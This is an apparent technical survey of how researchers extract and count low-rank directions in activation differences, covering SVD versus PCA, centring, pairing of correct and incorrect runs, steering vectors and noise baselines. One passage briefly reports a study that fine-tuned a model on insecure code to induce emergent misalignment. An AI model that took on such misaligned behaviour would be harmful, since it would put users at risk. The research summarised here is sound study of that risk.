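# Low-rank structure in the activation differences between stronger and weaker model behaviour

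## What an activation difference is, and four meanings of low rank

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them step by step, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can record these lists when the model gets a problem right and again when it gets the same problem wrong, or in a base model and again in a version trained further. Subtracting one recording from the other gives an activation difference. Researchers often report that such differences are "low-rank", meaning that each has thousands of coordinates but most of what differs lies along a handful of directions. If this holds in a useful sense, people could measure, monitor and perhaps copy the gap between a weaker and a stronger performance using only those few directions. But researchers use "low-rank" for at least four different things, and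 evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention module contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head brings information from other token positions to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at layer ℓ is therefore a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write out as

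h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector for the input token. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, usually in the residual stream, though some researchers work with the shorter vector that a single attention head produces.

A contrast is the pair of conditions whose activations someone subtracts, and the result for one example is a difference vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built one from two one-word prompts: they took the activations for "Love" and subtracted those for "Hate". In GPT-2-XL, one of the models they used, each such vector has 1,600 coordinates. Three coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model answers three questions, each once correctly and once incorrectly:

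| Question | Correct run | Incorrect run | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1, 2) | (2, −2, 1) | (5, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 6, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | (3, 5, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 2, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | (4, 4, −2) |

Stacking the vectors in the last column gives the difference matrix D, which has one row per example and one column per coordinate. The mean difference is the average of its rows, (4, 4, 0).

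### Rank, SVD and PCA

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of directions that can be scaled and added to build every row exactly. A matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (5, 5, 0) has rank one. The toy matrix has rank three, the most it could have. Real difference matrices usually have the maximum rank too, because noise shifts every row slightly. So a claim that activations have low rank almost always means that a few directions can build the rows approximately.

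The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes "close" precise. It writes D as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, the diagonal entries of Σ (the singular values) give the amount of D along each direction, and U gives how strongly each example uses them. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows. If the directions are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, the first k capture at least as much of that total as any other k directions. In the toy case, the rows have squared lengths 35, 35 and 36, which add up to 106. The first direction, halfway between the first two axes, accounts for 96 of this, the third axis for 6, and the remaining direction for 4. The matrix has full rank, but 91% of its total squared length lies along one direction.

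Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same operation after centring, which means subtracting the mean difference from every row first. The share it reports is a share of the variance. Centring changes the answer here because the mean difference lies exactly along the direction that held 91%. Once the mean is subtracted, the first principal component is the third axis, so two standard methods for finding "the" direction give perpendicular answers from the same nine numbers.

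Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to another difference between the recipes. A mean difference needs only subtraction and averaging, but PCA ranks directions by variance, so it also needs a way to measure length. Any share of variance therefore depends on the scale of the coordinates as well as on the model. Multiplying the third coordinate of the toy matrix by ten raises that axis's squared length from 6 to 600, which makes it the leading direction even without centring. The mean difference stays at (4, 4, 0) and the exact rank stays at three.

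### Why anyone expected few directions

The expectation comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along that direction should push the output towards the concept, and the length of the activation's projection onto the direction should measure how strongly the concept is present. The idea predates current models; in the word vectors of the 2010s, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

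There is also an argument from how these models produce text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set out the version due to Park and colleagues. At the last step, the probability of a token y after a prompt x is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for that token. Take the ratio for two tokens and the common factor cancels:

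log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(king) − γ(queen)).

Moving the final activation along one fixed vector therefore changes these log odds at a constant rate, whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues showed that all directions that raise a concept's probability are parallel, under a condition on how the model has learned the concept's odds. Training may produce this structure because, in the simplified model of text in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), next-token prediction and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent together favour linear representations. Some of the theory's predictions held in LLaMA-2.

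It is less clear how widely the linear representation hypothesis applies. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which linear directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak one, in which they suit only some. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Days of the week are a well-known exception to the idea that each concept has one direction, because models arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Yao and colleagues point out that this is still compatible with linearity if the claim is about a subspace (all combinations of a chosen set of directions). Correctness is harder to fit, because the theory deals with concepts like gender or language, where a single attribute changes. A model can get a maths problem wrong by misreading it, dropping a sign or stopping early, and the derivation above does not imply that these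 errors share a direction.

Early results from steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, still encouraged optimism. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings to GPT-2-XL and, at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), applied PCA to difference vectors from paired prompts and used the first principal component as a "reading vector" for detecting a concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averaged differences over hundreds of prompt pairs, where both prompts contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters. Adding the mean difference to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of hallucinating answers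 from 0.54 to 0.78. The same method had little effect on sycophancy, where adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

These results are weaker evidence for low rank than they look. A mean difference is a single vector however scattered the rows it averages, so steering with one assumes a one-dimensional contrast without measuring it. Later work has also found that steering works unevenly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models on 38 datasets and found that steering success correlated strongly (0.76) with the distance between the two sets of activations relative to their spread.

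### Four claims under one name

| Claim | What a researcher computes |
|---|---|
| Concentration: a few directions hold most of the variance across examples | The singular values of the difference matrix |
| Recovery: restoring a few directions restores most of the behaviour | The weak run's score after the change |
| Weight change: training altered the weights by a low-rank matrix | The rank of new weights minus old weights |
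| Layer agreement: directions at different layers resemble one another | The cosine of the angle between them |

In a typical concentration result, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of model variants and found an effective rank of about 4 to 12 in models with at least 1,024 coordinates. Effective rank is a soft count of directions, calculated here as the exponential of the spectral entropy.

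Testing a recovery claim requires an experiment such as activation patching. A researcher replaces an activation in the weak run, or only its part within a chosen subspace, with the corresponding value from the strong run. The recovery fraction is the share of the performance gap that this closes. If the weak version scores 40%, the strong one 60% and the patched one 55%, the fraction is 0.75.

None of the four claims implies any other. For example, a stronger model could differ from a weaker one at a single layer with 100 coordinates, where the weight change is the identity matrix. The difference vector at that layer then equals the layer's input, and the weight change has full rank.

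Activation differences can be concentrated without being low-rank in the other three senses. Suppose the first coordinate of the input is +30 or −30 and each of the other 99 is +1 or −1, all at random. The first coordinate then holds 900/999 of the squared length, about 90%. Suppose also that later layers don't use the first coordinate, and that each of the others determines the answer to a different kind of question. Restoring the first coordinate then recovers none of the gap, and restoring any other single direction recovers at most about 1/99 of it on average. If the next layer also swaps the first two coordinates, the leading directions at the two layers are perpendicular.

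Recovery can occur without concentration. If all 100 coordinates are +1 or −1 and every answer depends only on the seventh, patching that coordinate closes the whole gap, even though it carries only 1% of the variance. The weight change still has full rank, and swapping the seventh and eighth coordinates at the next layer breaks layer agreement.

Layer agreement is the easiest of the four to satisfy, because the architecture alone makes neighbouring layers somewhat similar. Suppose again that the inputs are evenly spread and each coordinate settles a different kind of question, and that the next layer adds nothing. The residual stream then carries the differences forward unchanged, so every direction matches its counterpart with a cosine of 1, even though no small set of directions accounts for most of the variance or recovers most of the gap.

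A low-rank weight change does imply concentrated differences at one place, the output of the layer where it sits. A rank-one change adds multiples of a single vector to that output, so the differences there have rank one. One step later, they may not. Suppose three units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The inputs (0, −1, −1), (−1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 0) all give an output of (0, 0, 0). If the weight change adds (1, 1, 1) to each input, the outputs become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding the same vector has produced three perpendicular differences of equal size, each about 55 degrees away from that vector. If each input represents a question that is answered correctly only when its own unit exceeds one half, restoring the differences along any single direction fixes at most one of the three questions. Correct and incorrect runs of the same model involve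 no weight change, and their differences may or may not be concentrated.

Real models show some sign of the same gap between variance and behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most baselines at steering and detecting concepts in recent benchmarks. Bhattarai and Alhanai estimated the intrinsic dimension of the difference vectors, meaning the dimension of the possibly curved surface they lie on. It predicted steering success only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39 across the six models. Intrinsic dimension and steering success differ slightly from the quantities in the table, since a one-dimensional curve can span many directions and steering success differs from recovery. Still, it would be surprising if concentration were a reliable guide to what controls a model's answers.

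### What a small subspace would be good for

The most immediate use is monitoring. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) fits a small error subspace for each of several selected attention heads, using correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. At every generated token, it checks how far each head's output has moved into its subspace. The number of multiplications this takes is the number of heads times the number of directions times the length of a head's output. With 16 heads, four directions and 128 numbers per head, the check takes 8,192 multiplications per token, which is negligible beside the billions that a model with 8 billion parameters already performs.

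A small subspace would also make a capability gap easier to explain, since a person can inspect five directions one at a time but not several thousand. It might also make it possible to transfer a capability from one model to another. Balasubramanian and colleagues took a direction from the contrast between Qwen3-4B-Base and its post-trained version (the same model after further training), mapped it into the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and raised accuracy on the AGIEval Math test from 61.1% to 71.3% without any training. The post-trained 14B model scored 67.8%.

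These uses depend on different claims. A monitor can use a direction that only correlates with mistakes, as long as the correlation holds. Transfer needs directions that change what the model does, and a variance calculation cannot show that a direction has this effect, however few directions account for the variance.

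## Building the difference matrix and extracting directions

To build a difference matrix, a researcher chooses which two conditions to compare, how to match examples across them, and which layer and tokens to record. These choices determine what the rows contain. The same rows can then look close to rank one or close to full rank, depending on whether the researcher centres the matrix.

### Choosing the contrast

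The most direct way to study why a model fails is to compare its failed and successful runs on the same problem. The researcher samples several runs, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and sorts them by whether the final answer is correct. Li and colleagues sampled up to eight runs per problem and dropped problems that did not produce both a correct and an incorrect one. The weights and the prompt are the same in every run, so only the sampled text can make the activations differ. Because problems without both outcomes are dropped, the matrix mostly represents problems of medium difficulty. A problem that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of producing both outcomes in eight runs, while one that it solves 95% of the time has a 34% chance.

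A researcher can also give one model two prompts. Balasubramanian and colleagues posed the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This method needs no answer key or repeated sampling, but the difference also contains the model's encoding of the instruction, and instructions barely change some behaviours. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the moments when a model stops to check or rethink its work, which often waste tokens. They took the difference between activations with and without a request to reflect less. Steering with this difference raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, only from 60.8% to 61.0%, while steering with a vector from the model's own reasoning traces raised it to 78.4%.

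A researcher can compare a model before and after training by running both checkpoints on identical text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 prompts, and took the difference between their activations at each token. Every token has an exact counterpart, so wording and length cannot differ. But the difference includes everything the training changed, intended or not, so Cao and colleagues don't assume that it encodes harmful behaviour and test this separately by steering.

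Activation vectors from models of different widths can't be subtracted, since one might have 2,048 coordinates and the other 4,096. If the models have equal width but came from separate training runs, the difference isn't meaningful, because coordinate 17 of one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore subtract within one model and use a fitted linear map to transfer the result to the other.

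### What pairing removes and what it leaves in

Suppose an activation is a sum of a part tᵢ that depends on the problem, a shift u that appears only in correct runs, and noise. The two runs on problem i then have activations

aᵢ⁺ = tᵢ + u + eᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ = tᵢ + eᵢ⁻,

and subtracting them gives dᵢ = u + eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻. The topic has gone. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for decomposing differences instead of the activations of wrong runs, whose leading directions would mostly reflect the topic and difficulty of the problem.

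Pairing matters more for a decomposition than for the mean. The average of n differences equals the difference of the two averages, so any way of matching n correct runs with n incorrect ones gives the same mean difference, but the individual rows change. Matching a geometry run with an algebra run leaves the difference between the topics in that row, and an SVD may return it as the leading direction. Topic affects the mean difference only when the two sets have a different mix of topics. If 80% of the correct runs but 30% of the incorrect ones concern algebra, the mean difference contains half of the vector that separates algebra from everything else.

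When matched pairs are not available, a common substitute is to average the activations of the samples that show a behaviour and subtract the average of the whole dataset, as Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. If a fraction f of the samples show the behaviour, the result is (1 − f) times the difference in means between samples with and without it, so the vector is shorter but has the same direction. This method does not correct for differences in topic between the two groups.

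Li and colleagues conclude that pairing leaves only the signal specific to errors. This follows from the equations above if a problem adds the same vector to both of its runs. But the two runs contain different text. The wrong one may be longer, use another method or contain more hedging, and the difference vector includes all of that. The effect of an error can also depend on the topic, since a mistake in geometry may not shift the activations in the same way as a mistake in algebra.

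Zhuang and colleagues compared paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "verify" with the other paragraphs in the same reasoning trace. The keyword paragraphs tend to come at harder points in a solution, so subtracting one group's activations from the other's doesn't fully cancel the content of the question. To correct for this, they recorded the model's activations while it read the questions alone, found the four leading directions, and removed them from the differences. This raised an existing method's accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.6 points.

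Fixing the labels helped much more. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times from just before each of 541 keyword paragraphs. The behaviour did not reliably recur for 93.3% of the paragraphs, and its average probability of recurring was 0.167. If only a fraction p of the labelled examples contain the shift u, their mean difference contains only pu, but the noise is just as large. Keeping only paragraphs where the behaviour recurred in at least eight of ten attempts added 7.0 points.

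Labels for correct and incorrect answers have a similar weakness because they apply to whole runs. If a run goes wrong 60% of the way through, averaging over all its tokens reduces the shift caused by the mistake to about 40% of its size.

### Layer, component and token position

Researchers usually pick a layer in the middle or somewhat later. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared positions in Llama-7B-Chat and got the best steering from the residual stream at layer 13. Zhuang and colleagues steered at layer 20 of 28. These layers suit steering, but the differences may not be most concentrated there. Building one matrix per layer is also safer than pooling layers, because the typical length of residual-stream vectors varies a lot with depth and the layers with the longest vectors would dominate.

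The residual stream is a sensible default source of activations, though a single attention head can show a local signal that is hard to detect once its output is summed with the others. A model has hundreds of heads or more, and some will separate right from wrong answers by chance, so Li and colleagues chose their heads on held-out problems.

The simplest option is to record activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. This gives one vector per example, regardless of the answer's length. Balasubramanian and colleagues used this token for both their prompt and checkpoint contrasts. It doesn't work for comparing two sampled runs on the same prompt, because the runs are still identical at that point and every difference is zero. The researcher has to record activations during the answer instead, either at marked places, such as the first token of each paragraph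 in Zhuang and colleagues' work, or averaged over all the answer's tokens.

Averaging over tokens reduces noise but also dilutes a signal that appears at only a few of them. Suppose the shift u is present at m of T tokens and the noise is independent across tokens. The average then contains (m/T)u, and its noise is smaller by a factor of √T. Compared with using one token known to contain the shift, averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if m exceeds √T. In a 400-token answer, the shift would have to be present at more than 20 tokens. Neighbouring tokens have correlated noise, so the real threshold is higher.

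When runs differ in length, the averaging method determines how much each one counts. Li and colleagues pool all tokens from a problem's correct runs, and do the same for its incorrect runs, so a 900-token run counts nine times as much as a 100-token run. Cao and colleagues average within each prompt first and then across prompts, which gives long and short prompts equal weight. Neither method removes the effect of position. If wrong runs are longer, their average includes later tokens, and the difference matrix will include whatever changes over the course of any long answer. Cutting both runs to the shorter length avoids this but may remove the mistake.

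### Six ways to extract directions

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations of example i in the stronger and weaker conditions, dᵢ is their difference, d̄ is the mean difference, and mᵢ is the midpoint of the pair. The last column gives the result in the ideal case where every difference is the same vector u.

| Method | What it computes | If every dᵢ = u |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ | u |
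| SVD without centring | Top eigenvectors of (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ | The direction of u |
| PCA of centred differences | Top eigenvectors of (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ | Undefined |
| PCA of points centred within each pair | Top eigenvectors of the covariance of all aᵢ⁺ − mᵢ and aᵢ⁻ − mᵢ | The direction of u |
| Class centroids | Mean of one class minus the mean of all class means | u/2, with two classes |
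| Contrastive covariance | The same displacement, projected onto directions where the class varies more than others | Some part of u/2 |

Im and Li proved that, of all single vectors v that could be added to the weaker activations, the mean difference d̄ brings them closest to their stronger partners, measured by the average of ‖aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ − v‖². This average equals ‖d̄ − v‖² plus the spread of the differences around d̄, which doesn't depend on v, so it is smallest when v = d̄. The theorem only concerns the distance between activations, so it doesn't guarantee any effect on answers.

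The mean can also miss an important direction. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network that generates particle-collision data, notes that individual pairs can show strong responses that cancel in the average. If half of the differences are +5 along some axis and the other half are −5, their mean along it is zero, but an SVD still finds the axis.

### What centring does to the count

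The two kinds of decomposition are related by an identity. If C is the covariance matrix of the differences, then

(1/n) DᵀD = C + d̄d̄ᵀ.

An SVD without centring decomposes the left side. Centring deletes the last term, which contains the shift that all examples share.

Centring has a large effect when the shared shift is large. Suppose every difference is a fixed vector u of squared length 9, plus noise with a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 100 dimensions, or 0.01 in each. The average squared length of a difference is then 10. Without centring, the direction of u accounts for 9.01 of this, or about 90%, and each of the other 99 directions accounts for 0.1%. Centring removes u and leaves only the noise, which is equal in all directions, so the top direction accounts for 1%. (With 1,000 examples, sampling noise would raise this to about 1.7%.) The entropy-based effective rank rises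 from 2.2 to 100.

The uncentred spectrum shows that the examples share one large shift, and the centred spectrum shows that they have nothing else in common. The shared shift may be all that matters for copying a capability into a weaker model, but only the centred spectrum helps to determine whether there are several kinds of mistake. A good report therefore gives the squared length of the mean difference, ‖d̄‖², as a share of the average squared length of the individual differences, and gives the centred spectrum separately.

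Published results often mix centred and uncentred calculations. Balasubramanian and colleagues extract their principal component from centred differences but compute their effective rank of 4 to 12 from XᵀX without centring. They call XᵀX a covariance matrix, although it includes the mean. A large mean shift could therefore account for part of the low effective rank.

Methods called "PCA" don't always centre the differences. Li and colleagues use the name for an SVD of uncentred differences. An earlier paper on classification, *Discriminant analysis based on projection onto generalized difference subspace* (2019), describes the same operation as PCA without data centring. EasySteer, a software library by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), has two variants. One applies PCA to the differences, and the other first centres each pair on its midpoint, which turns the pair into the points +dᵢ/2 and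 −dᵢ/2. These points average to zero, so centring them again changes nothing, and their covariance is DᵀD/4n. The second variant therefore gives the same directions as an SVD of the uncentred differences.

Decompositions also do not determine the sign of a direction v, since v and −v describe the same axis. Xu and colleagues project both sets of activations onto v and reverse its sign if the weaker set has the higher average projection.

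Evidence on which method steers best is mixed. In Im and Li's comparison, steering Llama-7B-Chat towards corrigible answers (those that accept correction by humans) gave 90% accuracy with the mean difference and 68% with PCA of differences. For answers that show self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 32%. The PCA vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two sets of activations, as one would expect if centring had removed the shared shift. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' search over models and tasks, the mean difference did better in 13 of 24 comparisons and PCA in the other 11. Xu and colleagues found that PCA did better on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.7% with PCA, 56.8% with the mean difference and 50.6% without steering.

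A likely reason is that the shift varies in strength. If dᵢ = sᵢu, where sᵢ differs between examples, the mean and the leading direction of the centred differences both point along u. Centring loses u only when all examples shift by about the same amount. Papers also use the same method name for different procedures, so evidence that "PCA" works best in one paper may be weak evidence about "PCA" in another.

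### Centroids and contrastive covariance

A researcher who suspects several kinds of failure can sort the runs into classes, by hand or with a clustering algorithm, and compare the class averages, or centroids. Let μ_c be the centroid of class c and μ_G the average of all centroids. The displacements μ_c − μ_G add up to zero, so C classes give at most C − 1 independent directions. For example, if the four classes are correct answers, misreadings, sign errors and early stops, the displacements span at most three directions, however scattered the individual runs are. This low rank follows from the number of classes, so it is not evidence about the model.

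Centroids also pick up anything that happens to be more common in one class. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to filter this out. They measure how far each class c scatters around the common centre with the matrix

S_c = Σ_c + (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class. For a target class t they then compute

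A_t = S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other classes),

take the k leading eigenvectors of A_t, and project μ_t − μ_G onto them. The weight r sets how strongly variation in the other classes counts against a direction.

For example, suppose the target class has a scatter of 20 along a topic axis and 9 along a concept axis, the other classes have 24 and 3, and the axes are uncorrelated. With r = 0, the topic axis comes first. With r = 1, the topic axis scores 20 − 24 = −4 and the concept axis scores 9 − 3 = 6, so a projection with k = 1 removes the topic part of the displacement. It matters that S_c includes the displacement of the other classes because, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out for the related Fisher criterion, penalising only the spread of a class still allows the whole class to shift.

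Xenos and colleagues tested the filter on training sets with a deliberate confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the filter, which used no topic labels, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Explicitly removing the topic direction gave a score of 0.583. In the main experiments, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task.

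The results are good evidence that shared variation distorts mean differences and that other classes can help to remove it. They are harder to apply to correct and incorrect answers, where there may be no other classes. With only two classes, the centroids lie at equal distances on opposite sides of μ_G, so both scatter matrices contain the same displacement term, and A_t keeps only (1 − r) times that term. At r = 1, the shift between correct and incorrect runs does not affect which directions the method selects. Part of the shift may still remain after the projection if it lies along directions in which one class varies more than the other. Where other classes exist, the method needs only a few of them. On AxBench, five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

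### Choosing the number of directions

Every method except the mean difference requires the researcher to choose k, the number of directions to keep. Explained variance alone cannot determine k, because a larger subspace contains the smaller one and so captures at least as much of the squared length, even on new problems. The researcher needs a measure that can get worse as k grows, such as a monitor's accuracy at detecting wrong answers or an intervention's recovery fraction.

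The standard procedure is to fit subspaces of several dimensions k on one set of problems, compare them on a second, and report the result for the chosen k on a third. The split has to be by problem, because if runs on the same problem appear in both the training and test sets, directions that only encode that problem's content will appear to generalise. Li and colleagues put all runs of a problem on the same side of a 70/30 split for this reason. When several values of k do about equally well, the smallest is the sensible choice, and the tie is worth reporting because it means the data don't determine the dimension.

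The best k often varies more than we would expect if a capability had a fixed dimension. Xenos and colleagues chose k by three-fold cross-validation, fitting on two thirds of the evaluation prompts and checking on the rest in rotation. For the personality trait of agreeableness, they got 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1 in Qwen3-8B and 32 in Gemma-2-9B. But fixing k at 32 throughout also beat all the other steering methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. Steering performance, at least, seems to be an imprecise way to measure dimension.

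The third set of problems matters because other settings are usually selected along with k. Four layers, three rules for choosing tokens and six values of k make 72 combinations. On 100 validation problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points. If all 72 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best measured accuracy would on average be about 12 points above the true accuracy. Real combinations overlap, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but measuring it requires problems that weren't used in the selection.

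## Counting the directions and comparing the count with noise

Cross-validation can find a k that works for a monitor or an intervention. A claim of low rank is stronger because it concerns how many directions the differences themselves occupy. That count depends on the formula used to count them, the number of examples and the shape of the noise.

### One spectrum, four counts

If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the difference matrix, direction i holds a share pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² of the total squared length (or of the variance, after centring). The list of shares is the spectrum. Suppose it reads 64%, 16%, 8%, 4%, 4% and 4%. Researchers summarise such a list in at least four ways:

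| Count | Formula | Spectrum above | Five real directions plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 1.6 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 2.2 | 20 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 3.2 | 141 |
| Directions that reach 90% | Smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 4 | 805 |

The last row uses the cumulative explained variance, p₁ + … + p_k, which is 64% for one direction, 80% for two, 88% for three and 92% for four, and an abstract could accurately include any of these figures.

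All three soft counts can be read as what Del Giudice (2020) describes as effective dimensionality, the equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. If k directions each hold 1/k of the total variance, all three formulas return k. When the shares are unequal, the formulas weight the small ones differently. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy-based rank. The effective rank of 4 to 12 for reasoning differences is an entropy count, so the participation ratio would be no higher.

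Even the entropy-based rank has two versions. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, define it on the singular values rather than their squares. For the spectrum above, their definition gives 5.1 when applied to D and 3.2 when applied to DᵀD, whose singular values are the squares of D's.

The right-hand column of the table shows a noisier case, in which five directions hold 10% each and noise spreads the other 50% evenly over 1,000 more. The counts now range from 10 to 805, so none of them is 5. The entropy rank and the 90% count mostly measure the noise here, so printing the whole spectrum is much more useful than printing any single summary.

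### The ceiling set by the number of examples

A matrix with n rows has at most n independent directions, and centring lowers that limit to n − 1. With 100 examples in 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,997 directions will show no variance after centring, whatever the model does.

Counting directions from a small set of prompts can mislead. For example, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 prompts and counts between 57 and 139 directions with singular values above a cutoff in the raw activations of a Llama and a Qwen model. It treats the rest of the space as having no effect on the output. With one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 200, although the models have 4,096 and 2,048 coordinates. A direction missing from the count may still affect the output on other prompts, or when someone steers along it.

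The participation ratio shows how the ceiling works. If all differences have the same length, the uncentred participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between two rows. The average runs over all n² pairs, including the n pairs that match a row with itself and have a cosine of 1. These add about 1/n to the average, so

1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/true.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a version with a further 1/d term, for experiments that record only a sample of the coordinates, such as some of the neurons in a brain region. If the true participation ratio is 50, a researcher will measure about 33 with 100 examples and about 48 with 1,000. If it is 5, even 100 examples give 4.8. A measured participation ratio far below n therefore cannot be explained by the small sample alone.

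The correction by Chun and colleagues leaves out the self-pairs. In the uncentred case, it divides the average of ‖dᵢ‖²‖dⱼ‖² over pairs of different rows by the average of (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over the same pairs. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tried it on Llama 3's activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected count was far too low, though its pattern across the layers was still roughly right.

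Noise, by contrast, raises the count. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures the dimension of averaged token representations, notes that estimation noise adds roughly equal variance along every direction, which raises the participation ratio. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 among the training seeds it compared, so uncorrected counts could easily have ranked the models by noise. The paper corrects for this by splitting the data into two halves and multiplying only values from different halves, because independent noise averages out of such products. Chun and colleagues do the same with two repeated recordings. To apply this method to correct and incorrect runs, a researcher could take two separate pairs on each problem, each with one correct and one incorrect run.

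### What pure noise looks like

Suppose every entry of D is independent noise with variance s². All directions then have the same true variance, but the measured spectrum is uneven, because the leading direction is by construction the one along which these particular rows vary most. For large n and d, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the nonzero eigenvalues of (1/n)DᵀD between

s²(1 − √(d/n))² and s²(1 + √(d/n))².

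With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, √(d/n) is 6.4, so the largest eigenvalue is about 7.4² = 54.8 times s². The total variance is 4,096s², so the top direction holds about 1.3% of it, almost 55 times its true share of 1/4,096. The weakest of the 100 visible directions holds about 0.7%, so the spectrum slopes downwards even though the noise has the same true variance in every direction.

Now add one real direction with extra variance ωs². *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a result by Johnstone and Lu for how well PCA recovers it. With c = d/n, the squared cosine between the real direction and the leading measured one approaches

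(ω² − c)/(ω² + cω)

if ω exceeds √c, and zero otherwise. The real direction in the example must therefore have more than 6.4 times as much extra variance as the noise has in any one direction. Below this threshold, the leading measured direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one. The same transition limits studies of ancestry, and *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* describes a conjecture that PCA cannot detect differences between populations that fall below it.

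Just above the threshold, the estimated direction is still a poor match for the true one. The cosine between them is 0.34 at ω = 10 and 0.84 at ω = 100, which corresponds to only 2.4% of the total variance. A direction that truly holds 40% would have a cosine above 0.99 with its estimate. Independent noise therefore can't explain published spectra in which one direction holds 40% of the variance, though correlated noise might.

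### Why activations need an empirical null

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that coordinates vary independently, but the coordinates of a model's activations do not. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of just 0.1. One direction, with equal weight on every coordinate, then holds 10% of the variance. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes this effect in natural images, where widespread correlations between pixels produce one eigenvalue that stands out from the rest. A few coordinates with unusually large values can also dominate a spectrum.

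The comparison therefore has to come from data. Statisticians often use parallel analysis, which *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes. The researcher shuffles the entries of each column separately, repeats this several times, and accepts the leading direction only if its singular value exceeds, for example, the 95th percentile of the top singular values from the shuffled matrices. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) replaces the shuffling with flipping the sign of each entry independently at random.

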